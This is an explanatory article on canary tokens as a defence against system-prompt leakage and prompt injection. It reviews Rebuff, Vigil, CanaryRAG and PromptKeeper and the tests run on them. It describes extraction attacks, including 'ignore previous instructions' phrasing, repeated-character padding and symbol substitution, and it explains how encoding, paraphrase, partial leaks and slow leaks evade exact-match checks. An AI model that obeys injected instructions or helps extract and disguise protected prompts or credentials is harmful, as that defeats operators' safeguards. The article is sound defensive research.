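# Canary tokens in system prompts for detecting prompt leakage and injection

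## What is a canary token in a system prompt, and what is it meant to catch?

A canary token is a random string that a developer puts in a language model's system prompt to detect leaks. It has no other function in the application. If the string appears in the model's output, some of the instructions have probably leaked too, so software can watch for the string and raise an alarm.

A shop's customer-support chatbot might have a page of instructions telling the model to answer questions about orders, stay polite and offer refunds only within thirty days, with the string 9f3ac07e at the top. If a user gets the chatbot to repeat the whole page, its reply will include the string. A filter searches the reply for 9f3ac07e before it is sent, and on finding the string, withholds the reply and logs the conversation. This character-for-character search is called an exact-match check, and it takes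 a line or two of code and no second model.

Developers can set this up with two open-source tools, Rebuff and Vigil. In their announcement of Rebuff, Pienaar and Anver (2023) called the string a canary word and defined it as a unique word or phrase that should never appear in the output.

### Leakage, injection and hijacking

A chatbot's system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which the application places before the user's text in the model's input. The model receives both as one continuous text. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, trace most of the security problems to this. Older software can keep commands separate from data, but in a prompt both are written in natural language, and models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear.

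Prompt injection exploits that tendency with text from a user or an outside document that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or file that the application later retrieves while serving someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. It showed that text on a web page could steer the chatbot in the browser's sidebar even when a human reader could not see the text. People often confuse injection with jailbreaking. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes them by what is disguised. A jailbreak passes off a harmful request as harmless, while an injection passes off user input as a system-level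 instruction.

In 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro attacked GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs and studied two outcomes of prompt injection, which their paper *Ignore Previous Prompt* names goal hijacking and prompt leaking. Prompt leaking means that the model's output discloses all or part of the system prompt, while goal hijacking means that the injection replaces the model's task. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines goal hijacking more formally. A system prompt S sets a goal G, and the attack succeeds when a malicious input P makes the model carry out a different goal G′. In the paper's example, the system prompt asks for grammar corrections and the attacker wants the model to declare hatred for humans.

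Leakage and hijacking can happen together or apart. A chatbot may recite its instructions and then go back to tracing parcels. Another may start recommending a fraudulent website without printing a word of its prompt. A canary token responds only to the leak, so it reveals a hijacking only when the hijacked model also prints the token. (Known-answer detection, which tells a model to repeat a secret string and takes the string's absence as the warning, aims at hijacking directly.)

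### Why developers want the prompt kept private

Companies tend to regard a system prompt as property, and *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* describes it as a valuable and confidential asset. According to Gakh and Bahsi, it is worth guarding because someone who has it can copy the application's behavior and learn enough about its technical structure to plan further attacks.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes what a leak can expose in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Its examples include database credentials, which an attacker can use immediately, and a bank chatbot's rules, such as a $5,000 daily transaction limit, which an attacker can then try to bypass. In one scenario, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. The attacker extracts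 the prompt and writes an injection to override those specific bans.

OWASP says the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. Credentials belong in systems the model cannot read, so that a leaked prompt does not expose them, and permission checks belong in ordinary, auditable code. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it answers, without seeing the wording.

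In August 2026, OWASP (2026) released the next edition of the list, which widens the entry and renames it "hidden context exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry now also covers descriptions of the model's tools, policy text that the application retrieves, and anything else the model reads but the user does not see. The new edition treats exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse, since an attacker who knows the rules can target an injection better. SC Media reports that developers should assume outsiders can discover all of this material and should never rely on it alone to control who may do what.

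A canary token is compatible with this advice so long as the developer treats it as an alarm. OWASP prefers that developers enforce rules about output, including a rule against revealing the prompt, with an independent system that inspects the output rather than with instructions to the model. Checking the output for an exact match to the token is about the simplest such system. Adding a token does not make it any safer to keep a database password in the prompt.

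The check also doesn't cover every way a prompt can leak. In July 2026 the vulnerability database OSV published *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an advisory about a web interface for language models. In the affected version, when any logged-in user made a routine request for the list of available models, the server's response included the system prompts that administrators had written. A filter on the model's replies would not have caught this leak because the prompts were not in those replies.

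### Honeytokens and stack canaries

Planting a false item and waiting for it to surface is an old trick. An essay published by Symantec (2003) mentions map-makers who drew bogus roads to catch competitors copying their maps. The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it on a security mailing list for information that should never travel over a network, so that its appearance there means something is wrong. Lance Spitzner (2003) replied the same day with a design in which a fake payroll document contains a twenty-character "tracking number" and the network monitor looks for that number. A canary token in a system prompt works in nearly the same way, with the system prompt in place of the document and the model's replies in place of the network traffic.

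The Symantec essay shows why the trick appeals to defenders. A hospital database may have hundreds of authorized users and millions of records, which makes it hard to keep track of who may read what. So the hospital adds a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. Since nobody has a reason to open it, any access is suspicious, and the hospital doesn't need to know anything else about normal behavior to detect it.

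The name "canary" comes from *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998), a defense against buffer overflows. In these attacks, a program accepts more input than it has set aside room for, and the surplus overwrites neighboring memory. The attacker's usual target is the return address, which determines where the program goes when the current function ends. StackGuard places a "canary word" beside that address, in the path of the overflow. Before the function returns, the program checks the word and shuts down if it has changed. The term alludes to the canaries that Welsh miners took underground.

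Normal operation never touches the planted value in a prompt token or in either of its predecessors. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, which proposes a defense that plants canaries in the documents a model retrieves. They write that stack canaries work "precisely because canaries are never accessed during normal execution". They also point out that a canary only signals that something has crossed a boundary and prevents nothing by itself.

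The analogy between prompt canaries and StackGuard's canaries is weaker than the shared name suggests. StackGuard's check assumes that the return address is intact if and only if the canary word is intact. Cowan and colleagues concede that this is false in general, because a stray pointer can alter any word in memory. The assumption holds well enough for buffer overflows, because the attacker can only write bytes in sequence and can hardly reach the address without overwriting the canary. A language model has no such constraint. It can print the third sentence of its instructions and skip the first, so a leak may not include the token. A prompt canary is also closer to a honeytoken, because it signals a leak by appearing outside the prompt, whereas a stack canary signals an attack when its value changes in place.

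### From the string to the leak

The reasoning behind the alarm runs as follows.

1. The string occurs in this system prompt and nowhere else. The developer drew it at random, so the model did not meet it in training, and neither the user's message nor any retrieved document contains it.
2. No legitimate answer calls for it.
3. Coincidence aside, a model can print such a string only by copying it from what it has just read.
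4. If the string appears in a reply, therefore, text from the system prompt has reached the output.

The first premise fails if the developer reuses one string for years or accidentally publishes it with the source code. It also fails after a leak, because someone who has seen 9f3ac07e can type it into a new conversation. If the chatbot quotes the message back, the filter raises an alarm although nothing new has leaked. Generating a new token for every conversation removes most of this problem. The second premise depends on what the string looks like. If a customer asks for a case reference and nothing else in the prompt resembles one, the model might well give 9f3ac07e.

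Accidental matches are easier to deal with because their probability can be calculated. The token in a prompt is random so that the same string is unlikely to turn up by chance. Cowan and colleagues also chose their canary words at random, but they did so because an attacker who can guess a fixed value can write it back into place and pass the check. Guessing the token in a prompt gains the attacker nothing against an exact-match check, since repeating it sets off the alarm.

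A hexadecimal character is one of the digits 0 to 9 or the letters a to f, so a token of k such characters has 16^k possible values. Eight characters give 2^32, about 4.3 billion, and sixteen give 2^64, about 18 billion billion. A match can start at L − k + 1 places in a reply of L characters. If N replies consisted entirely of random hexadecimal text, the expected number of accidental matches would be

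N × (L − k + 1) / 16^k.

A million replies of 4,000 characters contain about 4 billion positions where a token could start. For an eight-character token, the expected number of chance matches is 0.93, which gives roughly a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm. For a sixteen-character token, the expected number is about 2 in 10 billion.

Ordinary English rarely matches an eight-character hexadecimal token by chance, because almost any eight consecutive characters include a space or a letter after f. The risk of a chance match comes from replies that quote code or identifiers. A programming assistant might cite a software revision by its 40-character hexadecimal code, which contains 33 stretches of eight characters. A million replies with one such code each would produce about 0.008 expected matches. Eight characters are therefore enough for a support chatbot, but eight more add almost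 no overhead, so there is little reason not to use sixteen. False alarms are much more likely to come from an echoed or misread token than from chance.

### What the alarm leaves open

If the premises hold and the filter finds the string, the developer knows that some text from the system prompt leaked, but not that an attack took place. Pienaar and Anver say only that a canary word in the output "may indicate" an injection.

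The alarm does not identify who caused the leak. The Symantec essay describes the same problem with honeytokens: an employee who opens the decoy file may be a thief or may have opened it by accident, and the defender needs other tools to tell which. A customer who innocently asks what the chatbot can do could receive half the system prompt in reply. In an indirect injection, the user whose conversation contains the token may be the victim, and blocking that account would punish the wrong person and leave the planted web page in place.

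The alarm also doesn't measure how much of the prompt leaked. The sample attack in Rebuff's announcement is a request for the token alone. A reply that complied would reveal none of the instructions, yet it would trigger the same alarm as a reply that recited the entire prompt. It is worth logging replies because only their text distinguishes the two cases.

It is even harder to tell whether the model's goal has changed. The shop's chatbot did something other than its job for one answer. It may have gone back to handling refunds and parcels in the next, or the injection may have redirected everything it wrote afterward, including any instructions it passed to other software. The token would look the same in both cases, so the developer would have to read the rest of the conversation to find out.

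## How do Rebuff and Vigil plant and check the token, and how many leaks did they catch?

Rebuff and Vigil both search the model's output for an exact match of the token. Gakh and Bahsi tested them with 11,000 prompts that had already extracted an application's instructions. Vigil caught none of the leaks and Rebuff caught less than 1 percent, because the model repeated its instructions without the token. Adding a short passage about the token to the system prompt raised Rebuff's detection rate to about 72 percent, but it also changed what the check measures.

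### Rebuff's procedure

Developers using Rebuff call one function before the model runs and another afterward, as its README and the launch post by Pienaar and Anver show.

1. Rebuff generates a random word, by default eight hexadecimal characters long. It puts the word at the front of the prompt template, the fixed text into which the application inserts each user's message. The word sits between the marks that open and close a comment in HTML, the language of web pages.
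2. The application receives the extended template and a copy of the word.
3. The application inserts the user's message and calls the model.
4. Rebuff receives the message, the reply and the word, and searches the reply for the word.
5. If it finds the word, it reports a leak and stores the user's message in a database of known attacks. The developer decides what to do with the reply.

The documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a run of this procedure with real output. The application turns questions into database queries. Rebuff's token was 55e8813b, the model returned a query containing it, and the check reported a leak. But the test message, taken from the launch post, asked only for the token. The run therefore confirms that the check finds a token that is in the reply, but it doesn't show whether a model reciting its instructions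 would include the token.

The canary check is the last of Rebuff's four layers and the only one that examines the reply. The other three examine the user's message before it reaches the main model. Rebuff compares the message with known attack phrases, uses a separate language model to score how malicious it looks, and searches the database for similar attacks. For this search, it converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. Rebuff treats the message as an attack if its score against any stored attack is above a set threshold.

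The canary alarm comes only after the model has written its answer, which can be too late. An application that displays words as the model produces them may already have shown the user the prompt. A model that can send emails or change files may already have done so.

Rebuff stores the user's message after a leak so that it can block similar messages before the model runs. A false alarm can therefore lead it to block legitimate messages. If the shop's chatbot gave out the canary word as a case reference, Rebuff would store the customer's question as an attack and might then block other customers who ask for their case references. Developers can switch the storage off. If they leave it on, reviewing each alarm before the message enters the database would help prevent such errors.

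Rebuff is no longer under development. Its GitHub repository was created on 24 April 2023, about three weeks before the launch post, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects. That October the security company Protect AI released Rebuff as one of three free tools, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). The last version came out in January 2024. Suphi Cankurt (2026), who reviews security software on the site AppSec Santa, reports that the repository became a read-only archive on 16 May 2025. The Ecosyste.ms data fit that date, since they show the repository still open on 10 May, with its latest change nine months old.

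### Vigil's leakage mode

Vigil follows the same steps with a longer token and different delimiters. Its default token has 16 hexadecimal characters against Rebuff's eight. Vigil's README shows the marks around it, `<-@!--` and `--@!->`, which resemble an HTML comment but are not one. Vigil generates a new token for every conversation. (It also has a separate mode for hijacking, which uses known-answer detection.)

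An application using Rebuff must store the canary word and submit it with the reply to be checked. Vigil's check takes only the reply, so Vigil presumably stores the tokens it has issued. In a note on GitHub, Vigil's developer sketched a workflow that adds the user's message to a database of attacks when the check finds a token, much as Rebuff does.

Vigil never left its experimental stage, and its last release was in 2023, but other tools still use the same design. pytector, another open-source library, also plants a random token and searches the output for it. *Plant a canary token to detect system-prompt leaks*, from the documentation of the chatbot-testing tool pytest-wardenbot, describes a canary match as the strongest single signal in the tool's leak-detection toolkit, with "no false positives". A match may well be strong evidence of a leak, but the check is of little use if leaks rarely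 produce a match.

### The test on 11,000 leaks

Gakh and Bahsi built a small application in which GPT-3.5-turbo answers questions about stored documents. Its system message introduces the assistant and lists four abilities, such as reading a document by name. They wrote requests for that message and combined many of them with one or more techniques for getting past a model's defenses:

- telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions
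- inserting a long run of repeated characters to separate the request from the system message
- dictating an agreeable opening for the answer
- replacing letters with similar-looking symbols

They kept only prompts that reliably extracted the system message, 1,000 in each of 11 classes. They also collected 1,000 harmless prompts.

Gakh reported an earlier round of the same work in a 2024 master's thesis, *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*. To identify successful attacks, Gakh compared each reply with the system message and counted a leak when the overlap score reached 0.7 out of 1, a check that needs no canary.

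With default settings, Vigil's canary check detected nothing in any class. Rebuff's check detected 1 percent in the four classes that dictate the opening of the answer, and its rate rounded to zero in the other seven. It raised roughly 40 alarms in all. Gakh and Bahsi then moved Vigil's token from the front of the system message to between its second and third sentences, and the detection rate stayed at zero.

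They also changed Rebuff's check by adding a line at the end of the system message. The line introduces the canary word as a secret and tells the model to include it only when someone asks for that text or for the model's instructions. With this line, the detection rate ranged from 41 to 94 percent by class and averaged 72 percent. The table compares these results with those from Gakh's thesis, in which Rebuff's word was moved inside the system message without any explanation.

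| Attack | Default (Gakh and Bahsi) | Word moved inside the prompt (Gakh) | Explanation added (Gakh and Bahsi) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 0% | 43% | 41% |
| Symbols for letters | 0% | 30% | 42% |
| Repeated characters | 0% | 56% | 71% |
| Dictated opening | 1% | 84% | 71% |
| "Ignore" instruction | 0% | 56% | 72% |
| "Ignore" + repeated characters | 0% | 84% | 81% |
| "Ignore" + symbols | 0% | 21% | 80% |
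| "Ignore" + symbols + repeated characters | 0% | 42% | 84% |
| Dictated opening + "ignore" | 1% | not tested | 94% |
| Dictated opening + "ignore" + symbols | 1% | not tested | 77% |
| Dictated opening + "ignore" + symbols + repeated characters | 1% | not tested | 79% |

These rates count alarms per attack prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers vary from run to run, so some prompts that leaked the instructions during selection may not have leaked them during the canary test. In those cases the check correctly raised no alarm, so 72 percent could be a slight underestimate. This variation can't explain the zeros, because Gakh and Bahsi saw the instructions appear in the output without the canary word.

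Both tools as a whole flagged many more attacks than their canary checks did. Vigil flagged 83.8 percent of the attacks, and Rebuff, with the improved check, flagged 98.1 percent. All of Vigil's detections came from scanners that read the incoming message.

### Why the model left the token out

Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the token as part of its instructions. When someone asks for the "initial prompt" or the "first commands", the model may leave out a string of hexadecimal characters that comes before the first sentence. After trying some prompts by hand, they also proposed that the model reads Vigil's delimiters as comment marks. Programmers use comments for notes that the computer should skip, and a model trained on a lot of code might skip text marked this way too.

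The evidence for the comment theory is mixed. In its favor, Vigil's token stayed hidden even in the middle of the system message, while Rebuff's word, which had different delimiters, often leaked from the same position. But Rebuff's delimiters are the ones that mark a comment in HTML, so under this theory its word should have been harder to extract. Gakh also tried the word without delimiters and saw no improvement. The tokens also differ in length, and neither study varied length, delimiters and position separately.

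Position seems to matter more, at least for Rebuff. In Gakh's thesis, moving the canary word inside the system message raised detection from almost nothing to a little over half of 5,081 attacks. A model that starts copying at "You are a helpful assistant" will miss a word placed before that sentence, but it would have to skip a word placed further down to leave it out.

In the later paper, Gakh and Bahsi call this change "still very ineffective" but give no figures. The thesis has nearly the same sentence, with "very weak" in place of "very ineffective", next to a table with rates of 21 to 84 percent, so the later description may refer to similar rates. If so, the added explanation helped less than a jump from zero to 72 percent suggests. Across the eight attack classes that appear in both studies, the unweighted mean rose from 52 percent with the word moved to 68 percent with the explanation.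 Most of the gain came from two classes that combine an "ignore" instruction with disguised letters. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of attacks.

### What the explanation changes

A default canary appears only when the model copies the text around it. Gakh and Bahsi's explanation in the prompt gives the model a rule to follow, and the canary appears when the model applies that rule. The check therefore partly tests whether the model detects a request for its instructions.

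This makes two kinds of error possible. A model that recognizes a request for its instructions may print the word but not the instructions, which raises a false alarm. It may also fail to recognize the request and print the instructions without the word, so the leak goes undetected. The second error might explain why plain requests had the lowest detection rate. The paper's example of a plain request asks for a spell-checked copy of the first prompt, which looks more like an editing job than an attempt to extract the instructions. An order to ignore all earlier instructions is easier to recognize, and every class that contains one scored at least 72 percent.

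The rule also weakens the premise that no legitimate answer calls for the word. A customer who asks "What were you told about refunds?" is asking about the model's instructions, so the model might add the word to a harmless answer. Gakh and Bahsi restricted when the model could reveal the word to prevent such accidents, but the restriction works only as well as the model follows it. Gakh also points out in the thesis that an attacker who learns of the word can tell the model to leave it out.

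### An old model and a small application

The results come from one application with a system message of a few lines. A production prompt may run to several pages, which leaves more room for partial leaks that don't include the token. All the attacks were direct, meaning the user typed them, so the test didn't cover instructions hidden in a retrieved document.

GPT-3.5-turbo was also an easy target. When Gakh and Bahsi ran the same 11,000 prompts against two newer models, about 2 percent extracted the instructions from GPT-4o and 19 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't measure how well either model resists leaks in general, because the prompts had been selected for working on GPT-3.5-turbo, and an attacker would select prompts that work on the target model. Gakh and Bahsi report no canary results for the two newer models, which are now old too.

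There appears to be no published test of Rebuff's or Vigil's canary check on a model from 2026. Recent research has focused on other detectors. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) represents defenses that inspect the output with PromptKeeper, which applies a statistical test to the reply. *The Model's Tell* (2026) introduces LeakGauge, which appends a short text about disclosure to the input and reads the model's token probabilities before the model writes anything. In tests on eleven models, including the recent GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the signal LeakGauge uses separated leak attacks from other requests well, even when both the attacks and the protected text were new to the detector. It is unknown whether these models would repeat a canary along with their instructions.

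### How many alarms would be real?

A detection rate of 72 percent tells a developer how many leaks to expect among the alarms only in combination with the false-alarm rate and the frequency of leaks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

- a chatbot sends 100,000 replies
- 10 of them leak the system prompt
- the check detects 72 percent of leaks, the mean from Gakh and Bahsi's test
- it raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other replies.

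The check then raises about 7 true alarms (10 × 0.72) and 100 false ones (99,990 × 0.001), and misses about 3 leaks. If p is the share of replies that leak, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)),

which comes to 6.7 percent here. With Rebuff's storage switched on, the attack database would take in about 100 harmless messages along with the 7 real attacks.

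The same check would look nearly perfect on Gakh and Bahsi's test set, which has 11 attacks for every harmless prompt. It would raise 7,920 true alarms and one false one. Gakh and Bahsi acknowledge that harmless prompts are far more common in real use.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is probably too low for the improved canary check. Gakh and Bahsi don't report this rate in their table of canary results, but their other figures give a range. Rebuff raises an alarm when any of its layers does, and it flagged 34 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Phrase matching accounts for none of these, the separate language model for at most 21 and the database search for at most 7, so the canary check must have flagged at least 6. Gakh and Bahsi's own combination of scanners raises an alarm whenever the improved canary check does, and it flagged 16, so the canary check flagged at most 16. If all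 these figures come from the same settings, the false-alarm rate of the canary check is between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. In the example, that means 600 to 1,600 false alarms for the same 7 real ones.

A canary without the explanation should raise fewer false alarms, since the prompt no longer tells the model to say the word. Gakh's thesis recorded no false alarms on 50 harmless prompts after moving Rebuff's word inside the system message, but a true rate of nearly 6 percent would still produce that result one time in twenty. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 14,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a check is that reliable, a developer would need roughly 42,000 harmless replies with no alarms.

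## What happens when the leak is paraphrased, encoded or spread over several replies?

An exact-match check catches a leak only if a single reply contains the whole token, unaltered. It can miss a leak if the model encodes its instructions, rewords them, recites only a part or reveals them over many replies. Decoding each reply before the search can catch encoded leaks, and extra tokens can catch partial ones. A paraphrase contains no trace of the token, so detecting it takes a different kind of check.

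### Encoded and paraphrased leaks

Encoding changes how the token is written but keeps its information. If the shop's chatbot prints its instructions backward, 9f3ac07e becomes e70ca3f9 and the check finds nothing. A filter that also searches a reversed copy of each reply would find the token. The same approach works for any scheme the developer anticipates, such as extra spaces between characters or Base64, which rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 characters.

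The extra searches add few false alarms. Trying 100 transformations raises the expected number of chance matches about a hundredfold, but for a sixteen-character token and a million replies of 4,000 characters, the expected number is still only about 2 in 100 million.

But an attacker can invent a scheme that the developer didn't anticipate. Models also make mistakes when they encode text character by character. If one character of the token is wrong, the search misses it even after decoding, whereas a person can still read a sentence with a few wrong letters. A search that tolerates small errors helps somewhat. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared a tolerant search with a plain one for finding leaked credentials in replies. The tolerant search had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.51 for the plain one (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but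 its false-alarm rate was higher, at 11 percent against 8.

Paraphrase and translation usually remove the token altogether, because it has no meaning to carry over into the new wording, and no decoder can restore it. Filters that compare the reply with the system prompt have related weaknesses. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) notes that rephrasing defeats a filter that looks for shared sequences of words. The paper also tested a filter that compares meanings using embeddings. Its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so the filter could miss an English prompt that leaked in French.

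Xie and colleagues argue that paraphrase is a minor threat to the document collections they want to protect. An attacker who wants to rebuild a collection needs the original detail, and can't tell an accurate summary from one the model has partly made up. This argument is reasonable for technical manuals but much weaker for system prompts. An attacker who learns that a bank's chatbot enforces a $5,000 daily limit can use that information however it is worded.

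### Partial and slow leaks

A partial leak goes undetected if it doesn't include the token. Suppose a system prompt has 40 sentences, with the token at the start of the twentieth, and the model recites five consecutive sentences. There are 36 such passages, and five of them include the twentieth sentence. If all are equally likely, the check catches about 14 percent of these leaks. With eight tokens, one at the start of every fifth sentence, every passage of five sentences would include a token.

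Xie and colleagues tested different placements for tokens in retrieved documents. Against attackers who tried to evade the check, the detection rate was 88.4 percent with tokens between passages, 93.0 percent at the ends of sentences and 94.1 percent at the beginnings. They prefer the beginning because a token at the end appears only after the sentence has leaked. Extra tokens help only if the model copies them along with the text, and GPT-3.5-turbo rarely did so in Gakh and Bahsi's test of the default settings.

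In a slow leak, no single reply reveals enough to raise an alarm. An attacker might extract a password one character at a time, or learn a chatbot's rules by asking about them one by one. Joining the replies before searching them doesn't solve the problem, because other text still separates the leaked characters.

### A second run to catch evasion

CanaryRAG, which Xie and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to work even when attackers know about the canaries. It plants them in retrieved documents, not in the system prompt. Many chatbots search a private collection for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who asks enough questions can rebuild much of the collection from the answers. To detect this, CanaryRAG runs two checks at the same time.

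CanaryRAG searches the reply while the model is still writing it. It holds the text back in blocks at least as long as the longest canary and releases each block only after searching it together with the next one, so it can also detect a canary that straddles two blocks. If it finds a canary, it stops the reply. This largely prevents an application from displaying a leak before the check has run, although any text ahead of the first canary can still get out.

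The other check gives a model the same user message, wrapped in an instruction to reveal the canaries. The user never sees this output. A harmless message shouldn't interfere with the instruction, so the canaries should appear. A message that tells the model to leave out strange strings, or to encode everything it writes, will probably affect this run too. CanaryRAG raises an alarm if too many canaries are missing, and usually tolerates one because models don't copy perfectly. (Known-answer detection works on the same principle.)

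Xie and colleagues tested attacks that suppressed the canaries and attacks that disguised the output. In both, the malicious instruction took effect only after the model had finished another task, so that the second run might reveal its canaries before anything interfered.

| Attack | Output search alone | With the second run |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attempt at evasion | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Canaries suppressed | 51.8% | 94.1% |
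| Output disguised | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The second run helped most where the output search was weakest. But the 95.6 percent covers paraphrase, translation and encodings such as reversed text and Base64 together, so it doesn't show how well the check handles paraphrase alone. These tests also used only one of the study's three applications, a medical assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An attacker who could experiment against a live system might find better ways to evade both checks.

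The false-alarm rate was between 0.08 and 0.15 percent across the three applications. In the earlier example of 100,000 replies with 10 leaks, a rate of 0.15 percent would still produce about 150 false alarms. Xie and colleagues suggest cutting off a user only after several alarms. If false alarms occur independently at that rate, a user who sends 20 harmless messages has about a 4 in a million chance of triggering three. But false alarms are probably not independent, because a user whose ordinary question triggers the check may well ask similar questions afterward.

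CanaryRAG used 1.9 times as much computation as the undefended applications but added little delay, because its two runs happen in parallel. The second run used a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the main models in the test. With a much larger main model, the second run would add proportionally less computation, but the small model might react differently from the main one to a malicious message, which could make the check less reliable. A developer could apply the same design to a system prompt, but Xie and colleagues tested it only on retrieved documents.

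### Planted credentials and a running total

Chauhan and Revankar studied agents (models that use software tools) whose input contains passwords and access keys next to untrusted text. They planted fake credentials in the same format as real ones and searched the replies for them. An attacker looking for credentials has a reason to take a fake one but can easily ignore a random string.

Suppose the input contains m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker extracts one at random. If the check misses a leaked fake with probability β, the chance of detection is

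k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real key, four fakes and β = 0.01, the chance is 79 percent. It can fall to almost zero if the input shows which key a tool uses, because the attacker can then avoid the fakes.

Chauhan and Revankar also tested the search on single-turn attacks from public collections of prompt injections. It caught 30 percent of them, added 2 milliseconds of delay and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, though with that sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. A filter on the incoming text caught 60 percent of the attacks but also flagged 15 percent of the harmless prompts. Together they caught 82 percent with no increase in false alarms, so the canary search apparently found a little over half of the attacks that the filter missed.

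The search did much worse when a secret leaked gradually. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret. Searching for the planted credentials caught 6 percent of the conversations, while a cumulative leakage score caught 90 percent.

To compute this score, a trained model judges how well each reply matches the real secret compared with 16 decoys. An uninformative reply scores about zero, and one that clearly points to the real secret scores close to log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. The system adds up the scores and blocks the reply when the total reaches 10 bits. Since no reply can add more than 4.1 bits, a block takes at least three replies. The conversations that escaped detection had most of their attacks near the start and ended before the total reached 10 bits.

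Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary because the set of conversations is small and they made it themselves. The score is an estimate and can't guarantee a limit on how much leaks. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the application carries it over. More seriously, the prototype scans replies but not the arguments an agent passes to its tools, where many agents use credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this a "severe structural blind spot" and recommend scanning those arguments before the agent sends them.

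A running total would be harder to use for a system prompt, because the model is supposed to act on its instructions. Every correct answer about the shop's refund policy reveals something about the prompt, so the total could rise even in an innocent conversation.

### Testing whether a reply depends on the prompt

PromptKeeper, a defense by Jiang and colleagues, doesn't need a canary token. It uses a statistical test to check whether a reply depends on the system prompt and replaces the reply if it does.

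The test uses M, the average log-probability that the model assigns to each unit of text in its reply, given the system prompt and the user's message. Beforehand, the developer collects values of M for many replies written with the system prompt and many written without it. PromptKeeper then calculates how typical the new value is of each group and takes the ratio

Λ = f_with(M) / f_without(M).

A high ratio Λ suggests that the reply depends on the prompt. PromptKeeper lets a reply through only if Λ is below a threshold, which Jiang and colleagues set so that about 5 percent of prompt-dependent replies would pass. A higher threshold lets the chatbot follow its instructions more closely but protects them less, because a reply that follows the prompt also depends on it.

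When a reply fails the test, PromptKeeper generates another from a dummy prompt, which has the same length and form but contains only generic instructions. Blocking the reply instead could confirm an attacker's guesses. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant that had a secret limit of 100 words. The attacker had the model repeat sentences stating different limits. A version of PromptKeeper that blocked replies blocked only those with guesses close to 100, which revealed the limit. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every guess, right or wrong.

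An exact-match check wouldn't confirm guesses like these, since the repeated sentence doesn't include the token. But an attacker can still infer from a blocked reply that the request worked, then ask for the same text in a form the check would miss. A replacement reply would make it harder to notice that the request had worked.

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. Some attacks asked for the prompt, openly or in disguise, and others reconstructed it from answers to ordinary questions, such as what the chatbot can help with. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the words the attacker obtained matched the real prompt. The last column gives the score when the model had no system prompt to leak.

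| Attack and model | No defense | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extraction requests, Llama | 56.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Extraction requests, Mistral | 59.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary questions, Llama | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary questions, Mistral | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

By this measure, PromptKeeper removed about 99 percent of what the extraction requests gained from the prompt. It removed 78 percent for Llama and 60 percent for Mistral against ordinary questions. A canary check would be little use against them because the model can answer ordinary questions without copying any of its instructions.

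PromptKeeper needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. It also suits fixed system prompts best, since each new prompt requires new reference data. The two models tested had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, but Jiang and colleagues expect the method to work on larger ones.

### Tokens that report their own use

A developer can also plant a token that raises an alarm when someone uses it, such as a unique web address or a key to an empty cloud account. A server records any visit or login attempt. Encoding the reply doesn't prevent this alarm, because the attacker has to decode the token before using it. But the alarm may come hours after the leak, and it may never come if the attacker only wanted the instructions.

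The security company Dragos used such tokens to look for theft at companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three of these providers. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers sent nearly two million prompts between July and November, each with unique links and working credentials. These included keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. None of the three providers knew about the breach until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the keys within hours, and the planted keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

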